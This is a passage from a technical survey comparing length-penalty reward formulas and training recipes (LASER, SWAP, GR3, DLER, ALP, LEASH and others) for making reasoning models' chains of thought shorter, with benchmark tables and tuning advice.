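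The curve stops at 3,600 tokens, so it doesn't show how much accuracy L1 loses on problems that need more. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 7B models trained with L1's method. L1-Max scored 92.0% on MATH-500, one point below the original model, but on AIME 2024 it scored 44.5% against the original's 52.3%. It used about 4,100 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 10,600 for the original.

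Extending the method to longer budgets is harder. When Liu and colleagues trained L1-Max with a 16,384-token window, the reward fluctuated. They attribute this to the random budgets covering the longer range too sparsely. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a simple alternative, in which each budget was drawn from just five values between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens to speed up learning. The developers trained the model for about 300 steps with the exact formula and 100 with the maximum.

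### A bonus for finishing within a target

Unlike a cut-off, LASER gives a correct answer over the target length a higher reward than any wrong answer, although the correct answer loses the bonus. B's advantage is therefore +0.58 instead of −0.58. LASER also gives no extra reward for being shorter than the target, so the pressure to be brief stops once answers meet it.

With a target of 4,096 tokens, LASER scored 31.0% on AIME using 5,915 tokens. A cut-off at 10,240 tokens produced answers of similar length, 5,458 tokens, but scored 26.9%. The bonus seems to have improved accuracy at similar length, although a four-point difference on 30 problems is not conclusive.

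A fixed target can still be too generous for easy problems and too strict for hard ones. LASER-D therefore sorts problems by how many of the model's eight rollouts are correct and sets a separate target for each class. Every 20 steps or so, it measures the model's answers to a small sample of problems and chooses the shortest target for which

(share of answers that fit within the target) × (minimum number of correct answers in the class) ≥ 1

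The minimum number of correct answers is six for easy problems, three for medium and one for hard. The target must therefore be long enough for a sixth of the answers to easy problems, a third for medium and all for hard. In practice, the target for hard problems stayed near the 16,384-token maximum, so almost any correct answer to a hard problem earned the bonus.

The conference version, *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-Based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), reports that LASER-D raised AIME 2024 accuracy by 5.3 points and cut tokens by 64%, which matches the 1.5B result in the table. On the 7B distillation, LASER-D raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 58.3%. On the 32B distillation, a close variant called LASER-DE shortened answers by 38% on average but slightly lowered accuracy on three of four tests, including AIME, where it fell from 71.7% to 70.8%. Liu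 and colleagues suggest that the training problems were too easy for this model, which already solved 76% of them. If so, the smaller models' gains probably came in part from learning to solve more problems, which would have offset any loss from the penalty.

*Shorten After You’re Right* (2026) applies a length penalty only to correct answers that exceed the shortest correct answer by more than a set margin, and only once training accuracy is improving steadily. Responses to mathematics problems became 33% shorter with no reported loss of performance.

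### Penalties on single steps

All these formulas give a whole answer one reward, although some parts of it may be essential and others redundant. The method that Li, Li and colleagues propose, step-wise adaptive penalisation (SWAP), tries to charge only the redundant parts. It works as follows:

1. The program divides a reasoning trace into at most 25 steps of about 350 tokens each.
2. After each step, it measures how likely the model is to give the correct answer. The step's gain g is the increase in the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the answer's tokens.
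3. If a correct answer is longer than the median correct answer in its group, it receives a total penalty P = λ(L − median) ÷ median.
4. The program divides P among the steps in proportion to exp(−g ÷ τ), where τ controls how sharply the division favours steps with large gains. Steps that made little progress receive most of the penalty.

In the four-rollout example, the correct answers have a median length of 4,000 tokens. With λ at 1, rollout B receives a total penalty of 0.5, spread over about 17 steps, and the other three receive none. Steps that raise the probability of the correct answer to a new high also earn a reward.

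The method can undervalue a necessary step that doesn't immediately make the answer more likely, such as one that sets up an equation the model solves much later. It also adds up the rewards of all later steps when it trains an earlier one, so a rambling end can lower the reward for a useful opening.

The team compared several variants on the 1.5B distilled model. "Static-Penalty" penalises every step by the same fixed amount, while "Uniform-Penalty" calculates P as above but divides it equally among the steps.

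| Variant | MATH-500: accuracy, tokens | AIME 2024: accuracy, tokens | AIME 2025: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.4%, 4,777 | 26.7%, 12,571 | 23.5%, 12,247 |
| No length penalty | 85.7%, 2,594 | 32.5%, 8,027 | 24.3%, 7,602 |
| Static-Penalty | 83.7%, 1,276 | 25.2%, 3,264 | 20.6%, 2,702 |
| Uniform-Penalty | 86.4%, 2,064 | 32.9%, 6,568 | 25.4%, 6,163 |
| SWAP | 86.5%, 1,597 | 33.9%, 4,915 | 23.3%, 4,627 |

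Compared with no penalty, the fixed penalty lowered accuracy by 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and 3.7 on AIME 2025, but only 2.0 on MATH-500. It is close to a simple per-token penalty on correct answers, so a solution that needs 10,000 tokens is penalised far more than one that needs 1,000, even if neither is wasteful. It also shortened answers more than the other variants, which probably explains some of the lost accuracy.

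Uniform-Penalty did not lower accuracy on either AIME exam. Comparing an answer with other correct answers to the same problem therefore seems to protect accuracy on hard problems more than choosing which steps to penalise. Penalising the less useful steps mainly saved tokens. Over five tests, SWAP and Uniform-Penalty had the same average accuracy, 53.4%, but SWAP used 25% fewer tokens.

Training the 7B distillation with SWAP raised its score from 93.0% to 93.6% on MATH-500 and from 52.3% to 56.5% on AIME 2024. The SWAP model averaged 66.8% over the five tests, almost the same as LASER-D's 66.7%, and used 11% fewer tokens.

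### Multiplying the reward

Li, Lou and colleagues multiply the correctness reward by a factor that falls with length, in a method called group relative reward rescaling (GR3):

R = c ÷ (1 + α × L ÷ average length in the group)

With their α of 0.33, the four rollouts earn 0.87, 0.68, 0 and 0. When answers are marked only right or wrong, this formula also penalises only correct answers. It compares length with the group's average, whereas Arora and Zanette's formula uses the group's spread. Two correct answers of 100 and 102 tokens therefore earn 0.754 and 0.750, compared with 0.89 and 0.71 under Arora and Zanette's formula.

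GRPO would still magnify that small difference if every answer in the group were correct, so GR3 discards groups in which every answer earns the full reward.

Multiplication also works where answers can be partly good, as when another model rates a chatbot's replies. A penalty on correct answers only would then need a threshold for what counts as correct, and every threshold the team tried did worse than no length penalty. For Qwen3-8B, training without a penalty raised the score on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality, from 77.2 to 90.6 and doubled the average reply length to 2,343 tokens. GR3 reached 92.8 with 1,178 tokens, almost the same length as before training. The coefficient still has to be chosen, and the team used α = 0.33 for mathematics and 0.00133 for chat.

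After 800 training steps with GR3, the 1.5B distillation scored 44.0% on AIME 2024, using 8,760 tokens. It scored 41.0% using 12,885 tokens when trained without a penalty, and 34.8% using 6,684 tokens when trained with a cut-off at about 8,000. All three versions scored between 87% and 89% on MATH-500. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter answers concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter. Discarding the all-correct groups may also have helped.

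### Does the training algorithm matter more than the formula?

In *DLER*, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (a different team from LASER's) argue that three optimisation problems, rather than the penalty itself, caused the earlier loss of accuracy with cut-offs. They offer a remedy for each problem.

The first is noise, because early in training a cut-off gives many promising attempts a reward of zero, and GRPO then divides by a standard deviation estimated from just 16 rollouts. DLER still subtracts the group's average but divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch of 512 problems. AIME accuracy kept falling with plain GRPO, but with this change it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher at a similar length. These training runs are better evidence than the paper's proof that noisier rewards make GRPO's advantages more biased, because the proof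 treats the average of 1 ÷ (standard deviation) as rising with the noise, when it falls.

The model also stops exploring. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and tokens beyond the limit stop contributing to the update. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which begin a new line of reasoning, often hit the upper limit because they start out improbable. DLER sets the upper limit at 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%.

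Finally, many groups provide no training signal. At the start of training, all 16 rollouts received zero reward on nearly half the problems, mostly because they ran over the limit. Later, all 16 received full reward on about 40%. DLER discards both kinds of group and samples new problems until the batch is full. With this step, answers first became shorter and then grew again to use the available space, whereas without it they settled at around 2,000 tokens despite the 4,000-token limit.

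With all three changes and a 4,000-token cut-off, the distilled 7B model's score on AIME 2024 went from 55.4% to 55.6%, while its answers shrank from 13,241 tokens to 3,230. On MATH, its accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.2% and length fell from 3,999 tokens to 1,634. The 1.5B model improved from 29.8% to 34.4% on AIME, while its token use fell from 16,916 to 3,551.

The 1.5B result is strong evidence for DLER's argument. LASER trained the same model on the same problems with almost the same cut-off, and its AIME score fell to 19.2%, 15 points below DLER's. The formula can't explain that gap. Scores varied by only about eight points, from 26.9% to 35.0%, across the formulas in the LASER study that produced AIME answers of 5,400 to 6,000 tokens. But DLER's remedies may not explain the whole gap either, because LASER already used the higher upper limit and DLER trained on eight times as many rollouts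 per step.

Liu and colleagues also tried four penalties under the DLER recipe on the 7B model: a cut-off, L1-Max, LASER and one based on a cosine curve. Each gave a different balance between length and accuracy, and none was clearly best. The best combinations of the two all came from models trained with the recipe. The cut-off, L1-Max and LASER all give wrong answers the same reward at any length, so the experiment provides little evidence about formulas that penalise wrong answers for their length.

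An independent test was less favourable to DLER. Li, Lou and colleagues compared GR3 with four published 7B models, all based on the same R1 distillation. LC-R1 gives a bonus for short correct answers and for leaving out text after the solution, and AdaptThink learns to skip reasoning on easy questions.

| Model | AIME 2024: accuracy, tokens | AIME 2025: accuracy, tokens | MATH-500: accuracy, tokens |
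|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.4%, 13,213 | 39.4%, 14,032 | 92.1%, 3,994 |
| LC-R1 | 47.9%, 7,548 | 36.3%, 7,960 | 89.1%, 1,546 |
| LASER-DE | 51.7%, 4,931 | 36.7%, 5,048 | 92.4%, 1,580 |
| AdaptThink | 51.5%, 11,070 | 39.3%, 11,678 | 90.6%, 2,011 |
| DLER | 49.5%, 3,272 | 35.6%, 3,288 | 93.2%, 1,650 |
| GRPO, no length penalty | 57.1%, 11,079 | 44.7%, 12,540 | 92.1%, 5,006 |
| GR3 | 60.1%, 7,923 | 46.9%, 8,582 | 94.0%, 1,764 |

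All four models trained to be brief scored below the starting model on both AIME exams. AdaptThink lost less than a point on each exam, as did LASER-DE on AIME 2024, and these losses could be due to chance. LC-R1 and DLER lost about 3 to 4.5 points on each exam, though DLER improved on MATH-500. Among the 1.5B models in the same comparison, only LC-R1 scored below the starting model on AIME.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because four of the six models came from other teams with different training. GR3 also used more than twice as many tokens as DLER on AIME. The fairest comparison is between GR3 and GRPO without a penalty, both of which Li and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps. GR3 was two to three points more accurate and its responses were about 30% shorter on AIME.

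DLER's own figures also show a loss when the user samples several answers. With 16 attempts per AIME problem, the original 7B model found at least one correct answer for 83.3% of problems and the DLER model for 75.2%. The DLER model needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%. Liu and colleagues emphasise that these attempts, run in parallel, took 85 seconds, compared with 221 for the original model. But at the models' average lengths, they used almost four times as many tokens. At 1.5B, the DLER model needed twice as many attempts as the original to reach 80%, but used fewer than half as many tokens.

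Better optimisation also did not prevent an accuracy loss on a stronger model. When Liu and colleagues applied a version of the recipe with a 6,000-token cut-off to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, average response length fell by more than half, but AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute the loss to public training problems that were too easy for the model, and LASER's team gave a similar explanation for its 32B result.

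They recovered the lost accuracy by merging the two models' weights, which requires no further training. They kept only the largest 25% of the changes that training had made, multiplied these by 0.7 and added them to the original weights. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME with 5,013 tokens, more than the 3,867 used before merging but still about half the original model's 9,899. Simply averaging the weights had not worked as well.

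In the SWAP experiments, replacing a fixed penalty with one based on the median correct answer raised AIME 2024 accuracy by more than seven points, so the formula can matter a great deal within a single set-up. The formula and the algorithm also interact, as Lee and colleagues argue in their account of collapse. DLER divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps a mild penalty mild even when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. That may be one reason the four penalties differed so little under its recipe. Developers using plain GRPO have to choose the formula more carefully.

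## How strong should the penalty be, and should hard problems be spared?

Penalising length less on problems that the model rarely solves usually preserves more accuracy on hard tests than penalising every problem equally. Most methods do this by multiplying the penalty by the pass rate. They still need an overall coefficient, and published values range from 0.00000001 to 0.005 per token. Some developers therefore use a rule that adjusts the coefficient during training or switches the penalty off while accuracy is falling. Most of the evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, though one of the clearest comparisons used a model with 15 billion.

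### Why one fixed coefficient fits badly

Extra length helps far more on some problems than on others. As the earlier break-even figures showed, a developer who picks one penalty coefficient for a large set of problems will leave answers to some easy problems too long or make the model give up on some hard ones.

The penalty on a given problem also changes as the model trains. Suppose the model first needs 16,000 tokens to solve a problem and later needs only 5,000. With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens on all answers, a correct answer earns 0.20 at first and 0.75 later. The penalty is therefore largest at the start, when the model has the most to learn about the problem.

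Peng and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B once for correctness alone and once with a fixed penalty proportional to length. The penalised model scored 10.0 points lower on GSM8K, 0.4 lower on MATH-500 and 3.3 lower on AIME 2025, so the penalty was too strong for both the easiest and the hardest of these tests. The penalised model's GSM8K answers averaged only 224 tokens. GRPO may explain the damage on easy problems, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers, which cancels out the penalty's coefficient when every answer is right. The unpenalised run used an algorithm without this division, so part of the difference in scores may come from the change of algorithm.

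### Scaling the penalty by pass rate

ALP, the adaptive length penalty from *Just Enough Thinking*, measures the pass rate p in each group of rollouts and multiplies the charge for length by it:

R = c − βL × max(p, 1 ÷ K)

β is the penalty coefficient and K is the number of rollouts. Right and wrong answers both pay, and the minimum of 1 ÷ K means that even an unsolved problem carries a small charge. (The paper uses one symbol for both an answer's length and a normalising constant, but only the first reading makes the charge depend on length.)

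This scaling changes when a guess pays. While the model mostly makes full attempts, p is close to their success rate p₁, and the guess earns more only when

β(L₁ − L₀) > 1 − p₀ ÷ p₁

ALP therefore compares the penalty for extra length with the relative loss from guessing, not with the difference between the two success rates. On the earlier hard problem, the plain all-answer penalty favoured the guess, but ALP would favour the full attempt because the relative loss of 0.92 exceeds the 0.30 penalty for the extra length.

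Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, describe a 15-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow with a gentler penalty. Training stopped answers at 16,000 tokens, and the penalty applied only to the last 2,000:

R = c − w × (L − 14,000) ÷ 2,000, for answers between 14,000 and 16,000 tokens

The penalty weight w is p^γ for a correct answer, where p is the problem's pass rate, and 1 for an answer that is wrong or hits the limit. When γ is 0, every correct answer gets the full penalty. Raising γ reduces the penalty most for correct answers to hard problems. At a pass rate of 0.1, w is 0.32 when γ is 0.5 and 0.1 when γ is 1. They used γ = 1.

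Suppose the model makes ten attempts at each of two problems and gets nine right on the first and one right on the second. The table gives the reward for a 15,000-token answer, with β set to 0.05 per thousand tokens for illustration.

| Penalty | Pass rate 0.9: correct, wrong | Pass rate 0.1: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All-answer, fixed | 0.25, −0.75 | 0.25, −0.75 |
| ALP | 0.325, −0.675 | 0.925, −0.075 |
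| Apriel, fixed (w = 1) | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.50, −0.50 |
| Apriel, scaled by pass rate | 0.55, −0.50 | 0.95, −0.50 |

At 5,000 tokens, neither Apriel penalty would charge anything, while ALP would still take 0.225 from answers to the easier problem.

Apriel's scaled penalty is reduced for correct answers to hard problems but applies in full to wrong ones, and the model can't predict with certainty which it will produce. If it stops before 14,000 tokens with a wrong answer, its reward is 0. Continuing to 15,000 tokens gives a higher average reward only if the pass rate is above about 38%, compared with 50% under the fixed penalty. The reward therefore still favours giving up on the hardest problems once an answer nears the limit.

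### Results with pass-rate scaling

Pardinas and colleagues trained the same base model with the fixed penalty and with the scaled penalty, using the same data and algorithm, and tested both versions with a 32,000-token limit. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2025: accuracy, tokens | GPQA: accuracy, tokens | MMLU-Pro: accuracy, tokens | LiveCodeBench: accuracy, tokens |
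|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.3%, 16,600 | 68.8%, 10,500 | 76.4%, 3,500 | 61.4%, 14,900 |
| Fixed penalty | 71.7%, 11,100 | 68.9%, 4,500 | 75.6%, 1,500 | 67.7%, 7,000 |
| Scaled penalty | 78.3%, 11,300 | 69.8%, 5,800 | 77.3%, 1,900 | 70.8%, 7,400 |

The scaled penalty did better than the fixed penalty on all four tests, and on AIME it scored 6.6 points higher while using 2% more tokens. No run omitted the penalty, so the results don't show whether the scaled penalty itself lowers accuracy.

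Pardinas and colleagues also sorted the 30 AIME problems by how often the fixed-penalty model solved them. On the six it solved less than a quarter of the time, the scaled penalty raised accuracy from 10% to 22%. On the 19 easiest, accuracy fell from 96% to 94%. The five problems in between supplied most of the overall gain, though the pattern across the hardest and easiest problems looks like the intended effect. Sorting by one model's scores also exaggerates that pattern, because some problems were in the hardest group only because that model scored low on them by chance, and any other model would tend to do better on them.

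The evidence for ALP on hard problems is weaker. Training DeepScaleR-1.5B with it cut MATH-500 answers from 2,326 tokens to 646, while accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, length fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254 and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%. But these tests stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens, and the original model hit that limit on most AIME problems. When Peng and colleagues gave the original model 16,384 tokens, it scored 31.1% on AIME 2025.

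The model trained with ALP used fewer tokens than the original model even on AIME, although *Just Enough Thinking* describes ALP as moving saved tokens to difficult problems. The trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times for the original. The ratio rose because answers to easy problems shrank more than answers to hard ones, and because the 4,096-token limit restricted the length of the original model's answers to hard problems.

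ALP's coefficient in these runs was 0.0000001 per token, so a 10,000-token answer lost at most 0.001. That is negligible in a group with both right and wrong answers. But when every answer in a group is right, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales up even tiny differences in penalty to full strength, so most of the shortening probably came from problems that the model always solved. Results with a coefficient ten times smaller fit this explanation, as the R1 distillation's answers grew by 57% on MATH-500 and 9% on AIME.

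When every answer is wrong, the same division restores ALP's reduced penalty to full strength, so hard problems lose their protection. That may be why ALP training collapsed when Wang and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Wrong answers and the baseline for length

Peng and colleagues see two faults in the standard penalty. One is the fixed charge, which ignores difficulty. The other concerns the group average, against which training measures each answer. If correct answers earn 1 − γL and wrong ones earn 0, the advantage of a correct answer before any division is

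(1 − p) − γ(L − p × average length of correct answers)

Here γ is the penalty coefficient. The formula compares L with the average length of correct answers multiplied by the pass rate, because wrong answers add nothing to the total. A fair comparison would use the average alone.

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, at 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and γ is 0.05 per thousand tokens. The correct answers average 5,000 tokens, but the baseline is only 1,250, so even the shorter one counts as 2,750 tokens too long. The shorter answer gets an advantage of 0.61 and the longer one 0.51, instead of the 0.80 and 0.70 that a 5,000-token baseline would give.

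Both answers lose the same 0.19, so the incentive to prefer the shorter one doesn't change, but the push towards correct answers of any length weakens. GRPO restores nearly all of that push by dividing by the standard deviation, which gives the two answers advantages of +1.88 and +1.57, compared with +1.73 for both if only correctness counts. The fault therefore matters mainly for algorithms that skip the division.

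The remedy, called dynamic decoupled conditional advantage (DDCA), calculates the correctness and length parts of the advantage separately. The correctness part compares all the rollouts. The length part compares correct answers only with one another, using the same s(z) as Arora and Zanette, and multiplies the result by the pass rate. Wrong answers have no length part. The table gives results for the 1.5B R1 distillation, including versions of DDCA with one of its two changes removed.

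| Training | GSM8K: accuracy, tokens | MATH-500: accuracy, tokens | AIME 2025: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 85.1%, 1,921 | 86.1%, 4,166 | 25.0%, 11,202 |
| Fixed penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 84.3%, 3,069 | 23.3%, 10,160 |
| DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 86.2%, 3,248 | 26.5%, 9,616 |
| DDCA without pass-rate scaling | – | 86.3%, 3,044 | 21.9%, 8,992 |
| DDCA without the separate baseline | – | 86.5%, 3,973 | 25.4%, 11,111 |

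Removing the pass-rate scaling lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on AIME but did not lower it on MATH-500, as one would expect if the scaling protects hard problems. The AIME drop is 22 attempts out of 480, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Removing the separate baseline mostly made answers longer. Peng and colleagues predict the opposite, because they argue that the diluted baseline penalises length too much.

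On DeepScaleR, DDCA shortened AIME answers by 24% compared with training for correctness alone and lost one point of accuracy. It still has a coefficient to tune, and the best value depended on the test. Raising the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.3 improved accuracy on MATH-500, but on AIME 2025 every increase lowered accuracy, from 24.9% at 0.2 to 23.1% at 0.5.

### A coefficient that adjusts itself

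Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, have the developer choose a target length, and a rule then finds the coefficient during training. Each step works as follows:

1. The model answers a batch of problems. A correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1.
2. The program calculates how far each answer exceeds the target, as a fraction: excess = max(0, L ÷ target − 1).
3. It subtracts λ × excess from the score and keeps the result between −1 and +1.
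4. It updates the model with these rewards.
5. It averages L ÷ target − 1 over the whole batch, this time counting short answers as negative.
6. It multiplies this average by a small step size, adds the result to λ, and keeps λ between 0 and 1.

With a target of 4,000 tokens, λ at 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, a batch that averages 9,000 tokens raises λ to 0.10625. After 64 such batches, λ would reach 0.5, and the reward for a correct 8,000-token answer would fall from 0.90 to 0.50. λ starts to fall once the batch average drops below 4,000 tokens.

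A wrong answer already scores the minimum, so step 3 can't lower it further. The formula subtracts the penalty from every answer, but in effect it lowers only the scores of correct ones. The minimum also keeps a long correct answer from scoring below a wrong one, but the two can tie. At λ = 0.5, a correct answer five times the target length scores −1, the same as a wrong one.

The rule adjusts for a model that changes during training, but not for problems that need answers of different lengths. If half the answers take 1,000 tokens and half take 7,000, the average meets the target and λ doesn't change, but the penalty applies only to the 7,000-token answers. On most problem sets, those will be answers to the harder problems.

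The table compares LEASH with a fixed coefficient. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and HMMT 2025.

| Model and target | Original: accuracy, tokens | Fixed λ: accuracy, tokens | LEASH: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4,000 | 33.1%, 15,727 | 31.5%, 6,635 | 33.9%, 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 | 73.5%, 15,953 | 74.6%, 14,428 |
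| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 | 75.5%, 19,553 | 69.9%, 12,072 | 70.1%, 12,042 |

The adjustable coefficient helped in the first two settings but made almost no difference in the third, where the 4B model had the shorter of its two targets. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 74.6% to 66.5% in that setting. Adjusting the coefficient can't make up for a target that is too short. The comparison used only one fixed coefficient per setting, so a better one might have matched LEASH.

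In the 1.5B run, the penalty weight λ rose until about step 150, then fell close to zero by step 450. Average length on the training problems fell from about 9,000 tokens to about 2,000, half the target. Answers stayed short even with the penalty nearly gone, because the reward then favors longer answers only if they are more often correct.

Li, Ma and colleagues recommend setting the target to a fraction of the original model's average length on a sample of training problems, or to the length limit the model will have in use. They say the other settings need little tuning and one default works across models, but their own runs used two starting values for λ and two step sizes that differed by a factor of ten.

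### When to apply the penalty

A developer can also choose when to apply the penalty. Fatemi and colleagues propose training in two phases and leaving the shortening to the second. Moonshot AI has alternated between phases with and without a length limit. Other methods apply or withhold the penalty batch by batch.

The "lazy" penalty in *Shorten After You’re Right* acts only when three conditions hold. The answer must be correct. It must exceed the shortest correct answer in its group by more than a margin, 200 tokens in the logic experiments. And the share of correct answers in the batch must be within a tolerance, such as five percentage points, of the best share so far. While the last condition holds, the length part of the reward is 0.5 for a correct answer within the margin, and otherwise

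0.5 − (L − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

where both lengths come from the correct answers only. With correct answers of 900, 1,050 and 1,900 tokens, the first two get 0.5 and the third gets −0.5. If accuracy drops too far below its best, the length part becomes zero for everyone until it recovers.

In training on logic puzzles about two to eight people, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 93% with the lazy penalty and 79% without any penalty, and its final answers took 535 tokens instead of 2,632. When training used Kimi k1.5's reward from the first step instead, outputs quickly collapsed and accuracy became unstable. Penalizing only correct answers prevented the worst of these problems, and the other two conditions made training even steadier.

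In three mathematics set-ups, average accuracy ranged from 0.1 points lower to 1.7 points higher than with no penalty, and answers during training were 11% to 33% shorter. These results are weak evidence about hard problems, because the AIME scores differ by at most two problems out of 30. The accuracy condition can also keep the penalty off when nothing has gone wrong, because one unusually easy batch sets a record that later batches may not come near.

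Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, rank the groups in each batch by pass rate and apply Arora and Zanette's penalty, with α = 0.2, only to the top fifth. All other groups earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dai et al. trained Qwen3-8B this way and compared it with a run that always applied the penalty.

| Training | GSM8K: accuracy, tokens | MATH-500: accuracy, tokens | AIME 2024: accuracy, tokens |
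|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.4%, 2,370 | 93.4%, 5,577 | 74.1%, 15,326 |
| Correctness only | 95.8%, 2,355 | 94.4%, 5,440 | 72.7%, 15,154 |
| Always on, before collapse | 95.4%, 1,323 | 94.2%, 2,874 | 71.9%, 9,266 |
| Always on, same number of steps as switching | 94.6%, 250 | 86.0%, 507 | 32.1%, 2,037 |
| Top fifth of groups only | 95.5%, 1,114 | 96.0%, 2,990 | 74.4%, 8,714 |

With the penalty always on, accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps, while the switching run was still stable at step 100. But the switching run had penalised only a fifth of its groups, so by step 100 it had penalised about as many as the other run had by step 20. The switch may have delayed the collapse only because it applied the penalty less often. A run that penalised a random fifth of groups would test this. Dai and colleagues report one result that less frequent penalties wouldn't explain. At about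 94% accuracy on AMC 2023, the switching model needed around 5,000 tokens and the other model around 7,000.

### Pass rate as a measure of difficulty

ALP, Apriel-Reasoner, DDCA and the top-fifth rule all use the pass rate to determine which problems to spare, and LASER-D does the same when it sets its targets. DLER's difficulty-aware version tightens its cut-off on problems the model solves reliably. Measuring the pass rate requires no extra rollouts, since training already produces them, but it is an imprecise guide to difficulty.

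Each group contains few rollouts, so its pass rate is a noisy estimate of how often the model solves the problem. With eight rollouts, as in Apriel-Reasoner, a problem that the model solves half the time has a 29% chance of a measured pass rate of at most 25% or at least 75%. A problem that it solves 10% of the time has a 43% chance of producing no correct answers. The estimate also tends to be too high when a correct answer is penalised, because that answer counts towards its own group's pass rate. At a true rate of 10%, a correct answer in a group of eight receives 21% of the full penalty on average, about twice the intended amount. *Just Enough Thinking* advises using many rollouts for this reason, but each one adds to the compute needed for training.

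A pass rate of zero is also ambiguous. The answer key may be wrong, the problem may be beyond the model, or it may need 25,000 tokens when training caps responses at 16,000. Only the last is a reason to allow longer responses, but the penalty is the same in all three cases. Sparing hard problems therefore allows many long wrong answers. On the six hardest AIME problems, Apriel's scaled penalty lengthened correct answers by about 1,500 tokens and wrong ones by about 4,800.

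Some developers filter the problems before training. Li, Ma and colleagues removed problems that Qwen3-4B-Thinking always solved or always failed in four attempts, and Dai and colleagues kept only problems that Qwen3-8B solved two to six times out of eight. Such filtering removes faulty and hopeless problems, but also hard ones that the model might have learned to solve.

A problem with a high pass rate can still need a lot of work. A model may reliably get a long calculation right because it writes out every step, and ALP then penalizes those steps at nearly full strength. Guessing can also inflate the pass rate, since a model that knows nothing about a yes-or-no question still has a pass rate of 50%.

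The pass rate depends on the current model, which is partly an advantage. As the model improves, the penalty rises automatically. If shortening starts to hurt accuracy, the pass rate falls and so does the penalty. But the penalty falls only after accuracy has started to drop, and a smaller penalty doesn't train the model to write longer answers again.

### What to monitor while tuning

Accuracy on hard problems needs to be measured separately. When Dai and colleagues' always-on run collapsed, accuracy was 0.8 points below the original model's on GSM8K but 42 points below on AIME. A developer can sort a separate set of test problems into fixed bands by the original model's pass rate, then compare the models on fresh attempts, because reusing the attempts that set the bands would bias the comparison. Each band also needs enough problems. In the Apriel analysis, one of the four bands contained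 one problem and another contained four.

Answer length is most informative when measured separately for correct and wrong answers in each difficulty band. A well-chosen penalty should shorten correct answers to easy problems the most. If those answers barely shrink, the coefficient is too small or the penalty rarely applies. *Shorten After You're Right* tracks how often it applies by measuring the share of correct answers that exceed the length margin. If wrong answers to hard problems get shorter while accuracy on those problems falls, the model is probably stopping too early.

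The share of answers that hit the token limit helps to interpret both measurements. If this share is high for the original model, a penalty can seem to improve accuracy merely by making answers fit within the limit, as may have happened in ALP's tests at 4,096 tokens. Repeating the test with a larger limit shows whether the gain remains. If fewer answers to hard problems are cut off and accuracy holds, the model is finishing its work in fewer tokens, but if accuracy falls, it is stopping too early.

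## How have developers set the trade-off in models and products they released?

Developers increasingly train a model to reason at several lengths and let the user choose with an effort setting. In DeepSeek's published figures, the longest setting adds little on many standard tests but more than ten points on some very hard ones. Such figures rarely isolate the effect of a length penalty, because the versions being compared also differ in training data, token limits or instructions. The developer must also choose a default, which most users may keep. Anthropic lowered the default effort in its coding tool in March 2026 to save time and tokens, then reversed this about five weeks later after users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent.

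### DeepSeek-V3.2 and Speciale

In December 2025, DeepSeek published results for two versions of one model, trained with different length penalties. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the official version's reward for reasoning and agent tasks combined correctness, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek set stricter token limits for this version to reduce cost and waiting time. It trained the experimental version, Speciale, with a weaker length penalty to find out what longer reasoning could achieve.

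The table compares the two on six tests. IMOAnswerBench contains olympiad problems with short answers, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from many subjects. The last column shows the extra tokens divided by the extra accuracy, so it is only approximate.

| Test | V3.2: accuracy, tokens | Speciale: accuracy, tokens | Extra tokens per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1%, 16,000 | 96.0%, 23,000 | 240,000 |
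| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5%, 19,000 | 99.2%, 27,000 | 120,000 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3%, 27,000 | 84.5%, 45,000 | 290,000 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3%, 16,000 | 88.7%, 27,000 | 200,000 |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4%, 7,000 | 85.7%, 16,000 | 270,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1%, 21,000 | 30.6%, 35,000 | 250,000 |

V3.2 used 30% to 56% fewer tokens than Speciale and scored 2.9 to 6.7 points lower. The gap on AIME was less than one problem out of 30.

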